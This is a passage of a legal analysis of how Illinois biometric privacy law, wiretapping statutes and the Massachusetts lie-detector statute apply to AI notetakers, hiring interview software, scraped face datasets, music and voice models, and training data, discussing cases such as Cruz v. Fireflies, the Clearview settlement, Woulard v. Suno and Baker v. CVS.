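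A company must also have some control over the data. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*, the plaintiffs complained about face templates that Samsung's Gallery app generated and stored on their own phones. In 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit holds that BIPA does not reach biometric data* (2026) explains that possessing, collecting, capturing and obtaining data all require some control over them. Mayer Brown, which was among Meta's lawyers in *Zellmer*, calls the ruling significant for device makers and app developers. The ruling gives AI companies a reason to analyse voices on the customer's own computer without receiving the results. Most of the notetakers in the lawsuits instead send meetings to the vendor's servers.

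### "Speaker A" or a known voice

On 18 November 2025, Katelin Cruz joined an online meeting hosted by the organisation Western Illinois Dreamers. A participant used the organisation's account with Fireflies.AI, a notetaker that joins meetings as Otter's does. Cruz sued the company a month later. In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI Corp* (2025), her lawyers, Werman and Frawley, allege that Fireflies analysed her voice to distinguish it from the others and produced a transcript that attributed statements to her. The software can announce its presence in a meeting, but they say it never tells participants that it is collecting voiceprints.

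Her claims rest on the first two duties. Fireflies allegedly had no public schedule for destroying biometric data. Under its privacy policy, the company deleted personal information when it decided the information was "no longer needed". Fireflies also allegedly collected her voiceprint without written notice or a release. Her proposed class covers people in Illinois whose "Speaker Data" Fireflies collected over the previous five years, except anyone who had already accepted its terms.

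Cruz's lawyers have a strong argument that she never gave a release, but it is harder for them to show that Fireflies made a voiceprint. They rely mainly on the company's advertising of "Speaker Recognition", which "identifies different speakers in meetings and audio files", and say that this "necessarily" involves making a template of each voice. The word "identifies" supports their argument, but identifying "different speakers" could just mean telling one speaker from another. A transcript can also include a participant's name without any analysis of her voice, because the meeting platform may send the notetaker data showing whose microphone is active. Her lawyers do not explain in the complaint how Fireflies matched her name to her words.

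The case could depend on whether the software only tells speakers apart or also identifies them. A label such as "Speaker A" shows that two voices differ, much as Facebook's estimate of gender described Zellmer without revealing who he was. Software that recognises a woman from last week's meeting has identified her in the sense the Ninth Circuit required, even if she has never enrolled. An intermediate case is a company that stores its measurements of a voice with the participant's name. Even if it never compares them with another meeting, it would have what it needs to do so, which may be enough under the ability test.

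| What the software does | What the company could learn from the voice | Likely strength of a BIPA claim under *Zellmer* |
|---|---|---|
| Takes names from the meeting platform and does not compare voices | Nothing about identity | Very weak |
| Groups voices as A and B in one meeting, then deletes the measurements | That the voices differ | Weak |
| Groups voices and keeps the measurements beside participants' names | Who is speaking at a later meeting | Strong |
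| Recognises a speaker from an earlier meeting | Who is speaking now | Strongest |

Deleting the measurements may also help a company. The Ninth Circuit said it did not need to decide whether Facebook "collected" anything by creating a face signature and deleting it almost at once. A notetaker company could argue that it has not collected measurements that it deletes when transcription ends. That defence would be weaker if the company kept the recording, since it could compute the measurements again at any time.

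Cruz's lawyers also represent a man named Fricker, who filed a similar suit against Fireflies in the federal court in Chicago in March 2026, according to Top Class Actions (2026). Five Illinois residents had sued Microsoft that February over live transcription in its Teams software. UC Today's *Microsoft Facing Class Action Lawsuit Alleging Teams Illegally Collects Voice Data* (2026) reports their claim that Teams assesses the pitch, tone and timbre of each voice to work out who is speaking. In May Microsoft asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that its "routine transcription functions" are not personally identifying and so make no voiceprints, according to Law360's *Basich et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2026). The judge does not appear to have ruled. In September Zoom was sued on the same grounds over its AI Companion, according to Richards (2026), in *Zoom collected Illinois users'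 voiceprints without consent*.

Microsoft's argument is well suited to its case, which is in Washington state, where federal judges must follow *Zellmer*. The Fireflies suits are in Illinois, where judges are not bound by *Zellmer* and could still accept the plaintiff's broader reading. Even Barnes & Thornburg, a firm that advises employers, describes a voiceprint as the product of analysis that can "identify or distinguish" a speaker. If distinguishing speakers is enough, BIPA covers diarization even when the speakers are labelled only "A" and "B". The Ninth Circuit's reading is better, because a measurement that can only tell two people apart is a weak identifier. The Illinois Supreme Court has the final say, because BIPA is a state law.

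An earlier Illinois case, *Carpenter v. McDonald's*, concerned a voice assistant that took drive-through orders. Kaamel, a company that sells privacy services, interprets the case as depending on both which features the software measures and what those measurements can do. On that reading, a transcript alone does not prove that a company collected voiceprints. Recognising the same customer on another visit is much better evidence.

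Amazon has less room for this defence, because the Voice ID feature on its Alexa devices is designed to recognise known voices. The judge in a BIPA suit over Alexa said the class could include nearly 1.2 million people in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint, according to Legal Newsline. The dispute is more about whether Amazon gave proper notice and obtained releases than about whether a voiceprint exists.

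Cruz also has to show that the events happened in Illinois, since BIPA does not govern recordings made in other states. Her lawyers allege that both she and the host were in Illinois. Notetaker companies serve people in many states and may not know where a participant is, so to comply, a company would have to ask everyone or turn off voice comparison until it knew.

### Scoring a face in a job interview

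Hiring software raises the identification question in a different form, because the employer already knows the applicant's name. In *Deyerler v. HireVue*, job applicants alleged that HireVue's video interview software scanned the geometry of their faces to score them. In February 2024 a federal judge in Illinois let the main BIPA claims go ahead, although HireVue argued that it was not identifying anybody.

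The order came four months before *Zellmer*, and a court applying the ability test would need to know what the software recorded. A count of a candidate's smiles could not identify her, but a detailed map of her face, stored in her application file, could work as a template if someone later compared it with another picture. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces, so the suit is about past practice, but other vendors still face the same question.

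Having users' names can make the difference in a biometric privacy case, as in a suit over the filters in Meta's Messenger. The filters add effects to a user's face on screen, and Meta said that it neither stored biometric data nor identified anyone with them. Nelson Mullins' *Meta's bid to dismiss biometric privacy class action rejected* reports that Judge Rosenstengel found it plausible that Meta could match the scans to people, because users give their names when they set up an account. This is a generous inference at the start of a case. Meta can use an account name to infer who is probably holding the phone, but that doesn't show that the scan could identify the person without the name. By the same reasoning, almost any hiring vendor could identify applicants, because they all give their names when they apply.

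BIPA does not ban face analysis in hiring. A vendor meets the act's notice and consent requirement if it explains in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and gets a signed release. The act gives applicants no right to a fair or accurate score.

### Why a bank's voice check is exempt

A company that checks callers' identities by voice would find it hard to deny that it makes voiceprints, but BIPA still exempts some of these companies. Section 25(c) exempts any financial institution, or affiliate of one, that is subject to Title V of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 federal law that requires financial institutions to protect their customers' information. Biometric Update's *Financial institution exemption dooms student's BIPA class action suit* notes that BIPA does not apply "in any manner" to such an institution. Whether BIPA applies therefore depends partly on what kind of organisation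 the defendant is. In the case the article describes, DePaul University won dismissal of a suit over software that scanned students' faces during remote exams, because universities that handle student loans can count as financial institutions.

It is less clear whether the act's exemption for financial institutions covers their vendors. Amazon Web Services argued that it was exempt because it served John Hancock, a financial company. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas let one claim against Amazon go ahead, though he dismissed the claims against Pindrop, a voice authentication company. According to Biometric Update's *Pindrop exempted from biometric data privacy lawsuit*, he found that the act exempts financial institutions but not their service providers. In *BIPA financial institution exemption* (2026), Dorsey & Whitney, a law firm that defends companies, took a May 2026 appeals court decision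 in the Amazon litigation as a sign that the law was moving in defendants' favour.

The Seventh Circuit gave vendors a clearer victory that summer. The plaintiff in *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications* had phoned the brokerage Charles Schwab, which used Nuance's technology to recognise customers' voices. She said that Nuance had never obtained her written consent. On 28 August 2026 the court held that Nuance was exempt, as the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026) records. An automated summary of the opinion by law.co sets out the reasoning:

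1. BIPA takes its definition of a financial institution from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.
2. The Federal Reserve has determined that authenticating customers in financial transactions is closely related to banking.
3. Nuance authenticated customers specifically for Schwab's financial transactions.
4. Nuance was therefore covered by the exemption.

The Nuance ruling does not contradict the 2023 Amazon ruling. Nuance won because its own work was financial, not because it shared Schwab's immunity. A company that stored recordings for Schwab, or transcribed its staff meetings, would need a different argument. Jenner & Block (2026), the firm that represented Nuance, itself describes the ruling as covering vendors whose authentication work is "closely tied" to a financial institution's operations.

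The exemption is harder to apply to a vendor that checks voices for a bank and also for a hospital or clothing shop. The vendor could cite the words "in any manner" and DePaul to claim that its banking work exempts the whole company. But the court relied on the fact that Nuance served Schwab's transactions, which suggests that BIPA might still cover the vendor's other work. The ruling exempts much of the voice authentication that banks and brokerages use, but it is a poor basis for assuming that BIPA exempts all voice authentication.

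Because of the exemption, bank customers have to rely on federal regulators, since individuals cannot sue under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. A Schwab customer who objects to a voiceprint also loses the right to refuse a release, although a stolen voiceprint is arguably more dangerous when it gives access to a brokerage account than when it labels speakers in a transcript.

BIPA also exempts contractors working for a state agency or local government. Squire Patton Boggs' *2025 Year in Review* (2025) says the firm has won several dismissals under the two exemptions. A transcription company might therefore face a BIPA claim over a business meeting but not over a city council meeting if the council had hired it.

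### Texas and Washington

Texas's 2009 biometric law also lists voiceprints and face geometry. Washington's 2017 law is narrower. It covers only data that a company uses to identify a specific individual, and it excludes data generated from photographs and from video or audio recordings. Courts are still arguing over whether Illinois's law has either limit. Most of the software in the Illinois cases would probably fall outside Washington's law.

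Only the state attorney general can enforce the Texas and Washington biometric laws, although a separate 2023 Washington law lets individuals sue over consumer health data, including biometric data. Texas can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Its largest known result is a $1.4 billion settlement with Meta in 2024. Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), written by lawyers suing Meta, calls this the largest privacy settlement any state had obtained at the time. An attorney general with limited staff tends to pursue a few very large companies, while private lawyers in Illinois also sue notetaker companies, employers and universities.

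## Do these laws reach the data that models are trained on?

AI developers get training data mainly from the public web, from what their own customers say or upload, and from datasets that others have assembled. Wiretapping laws and BIPA regulate steps that come before training, such as intercepting a conversation or measuring a face or voice, and do not mention training itself. A claim over training data therefore depends mostly on how the developer got and prepared the data.

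### Clearview and scraped photographs

Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces. Judge Hamilton of the Seventh Circuit (2026), in *In re Clearview AI*, explains that the company copies photographs from public websites and uses AI to turn each face into a "facial vector", a set of numbers reflecting its geometry. A customer who uploads a stranger's picture gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the websites they came from. The results can reveal the stranger's name, friends, politics or religion. The National Law Review reported that the database held more than 60 billion images, from sources including social media, news sites and the payment app Venmo. Clearview searches these images as well as learning from them, so they are not strictly training data, but the litigation is the fullest test so far of whether BIPA covers material taken from the public web.

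The lawsuits began after The New York Times reported on the company in January 2020. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in an Illinois state court, and a federal panel sent eleven proposed class actions to one judge in Chicago. Illinois residents relied on BIPA. Their claim was strong because the company's product matches faces to names, so the company could hardly deny that its measurements identify people. Californians, New Yorkers and Virginians used state laws on publicity rights, privacy and computer crime. Everyone else had little more than unjust enrichment, an old doctrine that makes a defendant give up a gain it would be unfair to keep.

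Clearview's main constitutional defence was free speech. It argued that the photographs were public and that, like any search engine, it gathered public information and pointed users to it. In 2021 the judge in the ACLU's case refused to dismiss on that ground, and in 2022 the federal judge did the same. Both applied intermediate scrutiny, which upholds a law if it serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. BIPA does well on that test because it leaves everyone free to view and republish a photograph and requires consent only before someone measures the face in it. Clearview's best practical reply is that nobody can collect signed releases from millions of strangers, so for a scraper the consent rule works as a ban. No appeals court ruled on the defence in either case.

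Clearview settled with the ACLU in May 2022. It accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA, had to let Illinois residents opt out, and agreed to stop selling to the state's police for five years. Its customers are now government agencies and their contractors, a larger business that the settlement did not restrict outside Illinois.

The class actions took longer because Clearview had little money. The mediator, a retired judge, attested that it could not pay a judgment "in the tens, never mind the hundreds, of millions of dollars". The parties therefore agreed on a payment equal to a 23% stake in the company, due if Clearview went public or somebody bought it. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake or, until 30 September 2027, demand 17% of the company's revenue since the court's final approval. The stake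 is usually estimated at $51.75 million, based on a January 2024 valuation of $225 million. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the fund, each resident of California, New York and Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one. The settlement did not require Clearview to change its practices.

That last point drew the most criticism. In *Injury Equity*, Schaack (2025) saw a "special moral complexity" in deals that turn victims into shareholders, because they gain when the company that harmed them grows. A bipartisan group of states told the appeals court that the deal should stop Clearview from using class members' data or at least let everyone in the country opt out, Bloomberg Law reported. Public Citizen, a consumer group, appealed on behalf of two class members.

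On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit threw out the trial judge's approval of the settlement because everyone who had agreed to it on the class's behalf belonged to one of the four favoured states, so nobody had bargained for the people who would get a single share. The court also found it a potential "red flag" that all eight original class representatives had refused to agree and the lead lawyers had replaced them. It held, however, that a fair settlement could leave Clearview's business intact and could pay people in equity. The case went back to the trial court. Class members have no approved settlement, and Clearview could raise its free-speech defence again if new negotiations fail.

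The opinion's treatment of the claims outside Illinois matters more for other disputes over scraped data. Hamilton called the nationwide unjust enrichment claim "speculative" because Clearview had taken only public photographs and had not hacked or tricked anyone to get them. He agreed with the trial judge that the California, New York and Virginia claims were "novel and untested", since none of those laws specifically addressed biometric data. He was reviewing the fairness of a settlement and did not decide whether the claims would succeed. Even so, a company that scrapes faces runs a much greater legal risk in Illinois than in states with no biometric law that individuals can enforce.

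### Why scraping text is not wiretapping

No equivalent of BIPA covers scraped text, and BIPA itself expressly excludes writing samples. In 2023, the plaintiffs in two large proposed class actions sued OpenAI under a long list of other laws. Those in *P.M. v. OpenAI* complained about scraping in general, but their wiretapping claims concerned what users typed. They withdrew the suit within three months. In *Cousart v. OpenAI*, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a similar complaint in May 2024 because it was so long and full of distracting material that he could hardly assess the legal claims. The plaintiffs did not file another. Neither case produced a ruling on whether scraping can be wiretapping.

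The claim would probably have failed anyway. Wiretapping requires an outsider to acquire a message while it is traveling between other people. A scraper requests a page and the website sends it, so the scraper is a party to that exchange. An old forum post on the page reached its readers long ago, so the scraper does not intercept it in transit. The Federal Wiretap Act also exempts electronic communications that are "readily accessible to the general public". A scraper that got past a login would lose that exemption, but it still would not have intercepted anything, and a claim for hacking or breach of contract would fit better.

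In *Riganian v. LiveRamp*, the plaintiffs alleged that LiveRamp, a data broker, gathered personal information through tracking technologies, combined it with offline records and sold it. In 2025 a federal judge in California let their wiretapping claims proceed, WilmerHale reported. Unlike the scrapers in the earlier suits, which copied what websites show to everyone, tracking code can intercept a message in transit.

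Later suits over scraped text rely on other laws. Reddit sued the AI company Anthropic in June 2025 for breach of contract, unjust enrichment, unfair competition and interference with its property. ZwillGen explains that Anthropic wants a federal court to hold that the Copyright Act overrides these state claims. Reddit is suing for its own losses, not on behalf of the people who wrote the posts.

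### When a company trains on its own users

A company that trains a model on its customers' calls may well have intercepted them, but the training happens later, on a stored copy, so it is not itself an interception. Section 631 bans using the words of a call or message only if they were obtained through an illegal tap or reading, so a company that obtained the words lawfully can train on them without violating that section.

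Training still matters as evidence that a vendor listened for its own purposes, as in the suits against ConverseNow and Otter, though it did not help Lisota under federal law.

Such evidence does not help customers whose own provider trains on their data, since the provider was supposed to receive that data, so they have had to look for other laws. In January 2025 a paying LinkedIn customer sued under the Stored Communications Act, which also forbids a provider of communication services to disclose the contents of saved messages. LinkedIn had switched on a setting that let it use members' data for AI training, and had said that another provider might train the models. The plaintiff inferred that LinkedIn had passed private messages to outside companies, which was understandable because customers could see the new setting but not the data being used. He withdrew the suit about a week later,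 after LinkedIn showed his lawyers that it had not used private messages for training. Because the ban is on disclosure, it would not obviously have covered LinkedIn training its own models on its own computers.

The suit against Figma, which makes design software, has a better factual basis. According to Farley and Saladrigas, the plaintiffs in *Khan v. Figma* allege that the company changed its terms and then opted customers into "Content Training" by default. They sue on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, using theories close to contract and privacy law. Contract law fits the complaint because the dispute is about what customers agreed to, and the plaintiffs do not have to show an interception. But it offers no fixed sum per violation, and a designer may struggle to put a dollar value on having helped train a model.

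Consent is also central to a proposed class action described in Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI trained its models on sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent. OpenAI usually answers that users accepted its terms, but that defense is weaker here because minors can generally cancel contracts. The plaintiffs would still need to show that the training broke a law. In October 2025, a court ruled against an adult who complained that OpenAI had exploited the "cognitive labor" in his chats without paying him, because his complaint stated no legal claim.

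BIPA can apply to users' data if a company measures their faces or voices. Google paid $8.75 million in October 2025 to settle claims that it had built face and voice models of Illinois schoolchildren who used its classroom software, according to Loevy & Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026), written by lawyers suing Google in another case. Those plaintiffs had an advantage over people whose data a company finds online, because the children were Google's own users, in Illinois, when it allegedly took the measurements.

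### Datasets that somebody else built

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset meant to help researchers make face recognition more accurate across different groups. IBM started with about a million photographs that people had posted on Flickr under licences allowing reuse, and added measurements of each face, such as the distances between features. Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, two Illinois residents whose photographs were in the dataset, sued IBM and companies that had downloaded the collection.

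IBM had made the measurements, so the case against it was the simplest. In 2020 Judge Charles Kocoras allowed the claim that IBM had collected biometric data without consent, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*. He also held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue over the missing retention policy. The Flickr licences did not defeat the case at that stage. A photographer who lets others reuse a picture has not signed a release for scanning the face in it, and may not be the person pictured.

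Vance and Janecyk sued Microsoft and Amazon in Washington state, and both companies won in October 2022 because of where the events had happened. Illinois courts presume that a state law does not apply outside Illinois unless the law says so, and BIPA does not. The relevant events therefore had to have taken place "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. People working for Microsoft and Amazon had downloaded and examined the dataset in other states, and the companies said they had never used it in their products. This outweighed the fact that the plaintiffs lived in Illinois and had uploaded their pictures from there.

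The result is sensible for a company that downloaded a research file and forgot it, but as a general rule it would let developers avoid BIPA by handling the data outside Illinois. In the earlier case *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), however, the Ninth Circuit thought that Illinois legislators probably meant to protect people in the state even if some of the relevant activity happened elsewhere. But Facebook was dealing with its own Illinois users, while Microsoft and Amazon had never dealt with Vance or Janecyk. A developer that gets its data second-hand is therefore in the safest position, even though the people in the data know least about what it is doing.

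The Microsoft case also tested BIPA's ban on profiting from biometric data. In 2021 the judge dismissed a claim that Microsoft had violated the ban by using the dataset to improve its products, because nothing suggested that customers who bought those products received anyone's face data. Under that reading, a company can profit from a model trained on biometric data without violating the ban, unless the product comes with the data.

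### Do music models contain voiceprints?

Independent musicians have sued several companies that make AI music generators. Most of their claims are about copyright, but they also claim that the companies took Illinois singers' voiceprints without the notice and release that BIPA requires. On 16 October 2025, the Chicago R&B singer David Woulard and other musicians sued Suno, whose software generates songs from text prompts. Their lawyers filed a similar suit against the company behind Udio, a rival generator (Bloomberg Law, *Udio AI Music Service Sued Over Copyright, Biometric Claims*, 2025). In March 2026 the musicians sued Google over Lyria 3, which they say used 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music (Bloomberg Law, *Google Becomes Indie Artists’ Fourth AI Music Copyright Target*, 2026).

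AI companies' main defence in copyright cases is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. The musicians' biometric claim lets them avoid that defence. But according to the law professor Matthew Kugler, quoted in ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*, the biometric case depends on exactly what the companies collected, and the musicians may have to prove that the data can identify them the way a face scan or fingerprint can. Whole Foods paid nearly $300,000 to settle a voiceprint case, but it had allegedly used voices to verify warehouse workers' identities, which is not the purpose of a song generator.

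The musicians' most promising theory concerns how Suno prepared its data. Loevy & Loevy's *Woulard v. Suno Complaint* (2025) alleges that Suno computed and stored a "speaker-embedding" vector for each Illinois plaintiff, a list of numbers of the kind used in voice authentication. If Suno did that, it probably made voiceprints, regardless of how it used them. But the musicians make the allegation "on information and belief", meaning that they think it is true but lack direct proof. It also conflicts with other parts of the complaint. Their lawyers argue against fair use by saying that Suno did not study the characteristic timbres of voices, or anything else. They also support a claim about missing credits by saying that Suno stripped out names and cut songs into snippets so that nobody could readily identify the performers. Plaintiffs are allowed to argue inconsistent theories, and removing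 a name does not make a vector anonymous if the company can match it to a known recording. The musicians will still need Suno's records to show that the vectors exist.

Their other theory is that the trained model itself contains the voiceprints. A music generator typically learns by turning recordings into numbers, predicting missing or later parts, and adjusting its internal values, called weights, to reduce its errors. Every song adjusts the same weights, often billions of them, so the model has no entry for Woulard that an engineer could look up or delete. The weights summarize a great deal of singing rather than measuring one person's voice, which is what BIPA protects.

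However, models do sometimes memorise training data. The complaint cites Suno songs that allegedly reproduce a producer's spoken tag, and mentions Jason Derulo's habit of singing his own name. If typing a singer's name reliably produced that singer's voice, the weights would contain information specific to that person and linked to their name. This is more likely for a star whose songs appear many times in the data than for Woulard, whose band had released ten singles and one six-track project since 2019.

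Even then, the model would turn a name into a voice, which is the reverse of identification. An engineer could try to identify the person in an unknown recording by generating samples under many names and comparing each with the recording. But Meta argued in *Delgado* that using a model to create new data that could identify someone should not be enough. Treating weights as voiceprints could also make it harder for singers to license their voices. BIPA forbids a company to profit from a voiceprint even if the person agrees, so a singer's signed contract might not make a licensed voice model lawful unless judges followed the narrow reading in the Microsoft case.

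The voiceprint theory is stronger against companies that make synthetic speech. In May 2026 a group including the broadcast journalists Carol Marin and Philip Rogers sued Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others over voice products allegedly trained on their recordings, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*. Software that speaks in many voices often uses a separate list of numbers for each speaker, and voice-cloning software makes one from a short sample. An engineer could find and delete such a list. The plaintiffs would have to show that the companies made such lists from their voices, not only from the voices the products offer.

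Better-known musicians have relied more on right-of-publicity laws, which protect a person's name, voice and likeness from commercial use. Jason Isbell and David Lowery sued Suno in Boston in August 2026 under BIPA and the right-of-publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico. The Chicks and 15 others joined on 24 November. Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, writes that the next day the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss. The judge did so in light of the new complaint, which had replaced the one Suno was challenging, so the order seems to decide nothing about the merits.

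The new plaintiffs say that typing "Franz Nicolay" into Suno's latest model produces accordion-led folk-punk, and that "Willie Colón" produces salsa with trombones and his name in the lyrics. Suno says that it converts artists' names into general musical descriptions. The examples support the publicity claims better than the biometric one, because they suggest that the model associates a name with a style, but an accordion part gives no information about the measurements of Nicolay's voice.

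Courts could decide the Illinois suits on location before anyone examines a model. Suno (2026), which is based in Massachusetts, asked the Illinois court to dismiss or transfer Woulard's case because the court had no authority over the company. Udio argued in April that running a website people can open in Illinois does not let an Illinois court judge how it developed its technology, according to Law360's *Woulard et al v. Uncharted Labs, Inc. et al*. Isbell's group avoided this objection by suing Suno in its home state. Suno can still argue that any measuring of voices took place outside Illinois, the same kind of objection that defeated Vance. Woulard can answer that he recorded his vocals in Illinois, but Vance lost even though he had uploaded his photographs from there.

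## Is an AI job interview a lie detector test?

Some companies have promoted interview software as a way to judge whether applicants are honest. Such software may fall under the federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act and section 19B of chapter 149 of the Massachusetts General Laws, which both ban lie detector tests at work. The two laws define a lie detector test differently, and applicants have relied mainly on the Massachusetts law.

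### Two definitions

The federal act covers only polygraphs, stress analysers and similar devices. The listed machines measure signs of stress in the body or voice, so software that detects tension in an applicant's voice could well count as similar. Software that scores a transcript of the answers probably would not, because the Department of Labor's regulations exclude written and oral honesty tests, "machine-scored or otherwise".

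Section 19B can cover any test with a forbidden purpose, even one that does not resemble a polygraph. Under the definition quoted in FindLaw's *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation*, someone must operate the test, or an examiner must use or interpret its results, "for the purpose of purporting to assist in" detecting deception, verifying truthfulness or giving a diagnostic opinion on a person's honesty. The word "purporting" means the test need not work, and "assist" means it need not reach a verdict by itself.

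| | Federal act | Section 19B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests covered | Polygraphs, stress analysers and similar devices | Any device or written examination with the banned purpose |
| Written honesty tests | Excluded by regulation | Covered |
| Employers | Private only | Private and public |
| Required notice | Poster in the workplace | Statement on every job application |

In *Saliba v. City of Worcester* (2017), Justice Agnes of the Massachusetts Appeals Court confirmed that the state law binds public employers and applies wherever the test takes place.

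HireVue, whose video interviews also led to a BIPA suit, has stopped analysing applicants' video and audio but still uses machine learning to score transcripts, according to a 2023 Boston Globe story cited in New England Biz Law Update's *Federal judge allows lawsuit against CVS to proceed*. That change probably takes its interviews further from the federal definition of a lie detector. It helps employers much less in Massachusetts, where a written examination can count as a lie detector test.

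### The CVS interview

Brendan Baker applied for a supply chain job with the pharmacy chain CVS in Massachusetts around January 2021 and took a HireVue interview. CVS did not hire him. His lawyers' *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) describes the scoring. Applicants recorded answers to questions such as "What does integrity mean to you?" HireVue sent the recordings to Affectiva, whose software labels facial movements and tracks expressions such as fear, contempt and smirks. HireVue combined such data with voice intonation, eye contact and other inputs to judge how well the applicant would fit in, and gave the employer an "employability" score.

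Much of the complaint's account of the scoring comes from a law journal article, *The Modern Lie Detector* (Hinkle, 2021). The complaint's evidence that HireVue used Affectiva includes slides from a 2016 event. Baker applied at about the time HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing faces, so CVS might have been able to show that nobody analysed his.

His lawyers also quoted HireVue's marketing and one of its patents. The marketing said that video interviewing could let employers "scale your lie detection" and "screen out embellishers", and described a conscientious employee as having "an innate sense of integrity and honor". The patent listed honesty and integrity among more than twenty qualities that an interview might assess. The marketing is weaker evidence than it first appears, because "your lie detection" could mean a recruiter's own judgement while watching more videos, and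 a description of a good employee is not a claim that software can measure honour. The patent is more useful to Baker because it concerns what an interview assesses.

CVS sought to dismiss only Baker's claim about a missing notice and did not ask the court to decide whether the interview was a lie detector test. Section 19B requires every application for a job in the state to warn that lie detector tests are unlawful, and the form on CVS's website did not. CVS argued that individuals cannot sue over the notice and that Baker lacked standing because the missing notice had not harmed him.

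Judge Patti Saris rejected both arguments. The statute lets anyone "aggrieved by a violation of subsection (2)" sue, and the notice requirement is in subsection (2). On standing, CVS relied on *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), in which the Supreme Court found no injury when a credit agency sent a customer the required information in the wrong format. Saris replied that Baker had received no notice at all and had taken the interview as a result. She thought the notice "would have primed him to view the interview more critically", even though it would not have told him that HireVue's interview was a lie detector test.

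Accounts of the case give two dates for CVS's defeat. Manganis (2023), in *CVS Can't Defeat Job Seeker's AI Lie Detector Claim*, reported that a judge had refused on 30 October 2023 to end the case. Baker filed his second amended complaint ten days later, and CVS then made its standing argument in a separate motion. Saris's written opinion of 16 February 2024 dealt with both motions, so it covers both of CVS's objections.

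The parties reported a tentative settlement on 17 July 2024, according to Law360's *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation et al* (2023). No judge had decided by then whether a HireVue interview is a lie detector test. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises employers, says in *Class Action Litigation Over Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute Surges* (2025) that a federal court found that a video interview technology met the definition. If the firm meant Baker's case, that is a mistake, because Saris noted that CVS had not challenged whether the interview met the definition.

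### Why purpose decided the JPMorgan case

Mozart Saint Cyr applied to JPMorgan Chase in 2023 and 2024 and took a HireVue interview. Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal Lie Detection?* summarises his allegations that the software analysed his language, tone and facial cues, produced a score and could evaluate traits including integrity. Unlike CVS, JPMorgan challenged the lie detector claim itself, and Judge Brian Murphy dismissed that claim on 22 October 2025.

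His opinion, excerpted in Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Employment – AI – Lie detector* (2025), begins by noting that the definition is so broad that almost anything could be a lie detector test if an employer used it as one. An employer who gave applicants an IQ test in the belief that people with certain scores are deceitful would probably break the law, even if the belief is silly. Since the list of devices excludes so little, whether a test is lawful has to depend on its purpose. Saint Cyr had shown only that HireVue interviews "could constitute lie detector tests when used for that purpose". HireVue's advertising mattered only if it made it plausible that JPMorgan had used the interview to assess honesty.

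The complaint itself made that harder to believe because it said, also citing Hinkle's article, that HireVue develops its scoring criteria with each employer. This helps a plaintiff by showing that an employer could ask HireVue to measure honesty. But Judge Murphy concluded that one employer's interview reveals little about another's, and that JPMorgan might have wanted to measure any number of lawful things. Some judges in wiretapping cases, by contrast, have treated what a vendor could do with a call as enough.

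Saint Cyr could have pointed out that the statute also covers a device "operated" for the banned purpose and binds an employer's agent. Because HireVue runs the software, its own purpose might count. That reading is plausible where a vendor actually scores honesty, because the employer has then given the applicant an honesty test even if it never reads the result. It might not have saved this complaint, which alleged that the software could evaluate integrity without showing that it had evaluated Saint Cyr's.

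The ruling leaves applicants with a practical problem, because the best evidence of purpose is the list of qualities the employer asked HireVue to score, and they rarely see it before suing. *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law* (Cullen, 2026) reported that judges of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Massachusetts and nearby states, seemed doubtful about the claim over JPMorgan's tool at a hearing on 28 July. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

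Justin Korn, who applied for a job at Amazon, got further with his lawsuit because the company had told applicants what it was checking for. He had to complete a "Workstyle Assessment", which asked applicants to rate statements about planning, persistence, reliability and emotional awareness, according to The Employer Handbook's *Is Your Hiring Assessment a Lie Detector in Disguise?*, a blog post for employers. None of those subjects is honesty, but Amazon told applicants that it "uses mechanisms to detect suspicious test behavior and responses", and gave attempts to "plagiarize, fabricate, or use outside assistance" as examples, HR Dive reported. On 18 February 2026, Judge William Young held that the assessment could plausibly be a lie detector test, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Unable to Slip Job-Seeker's Lie Detector AI Claims* (2026).

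Plagiarism and outside help concern who wrote an answer, not whether it is true, and a law that treated every check for cheating as a lie detector would cover most online exams. The word "fabricate" helps Korn, since checking for fabricated answers is hard to distinguish from verifying truthfulness. Two weeks earlier, a Massachusetts judge had dismissed a proposed class action against the telephone company AT&T. Manganis (2026) reported in *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims* that the plaintiff had objected to an instruction to answer honestly. Such an instruction does not test whether the answers are honest, so the two results are compatible.

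The Employer Handbook advises employers not to describe their assessments as detecting dishonesty. This is sensible for avoiding lawsuits, but an employer can do it without changing what the software does. Applicants would then know less about how the employer judges them and have less evidence for a lawsuit.

### Employers that left out the notice

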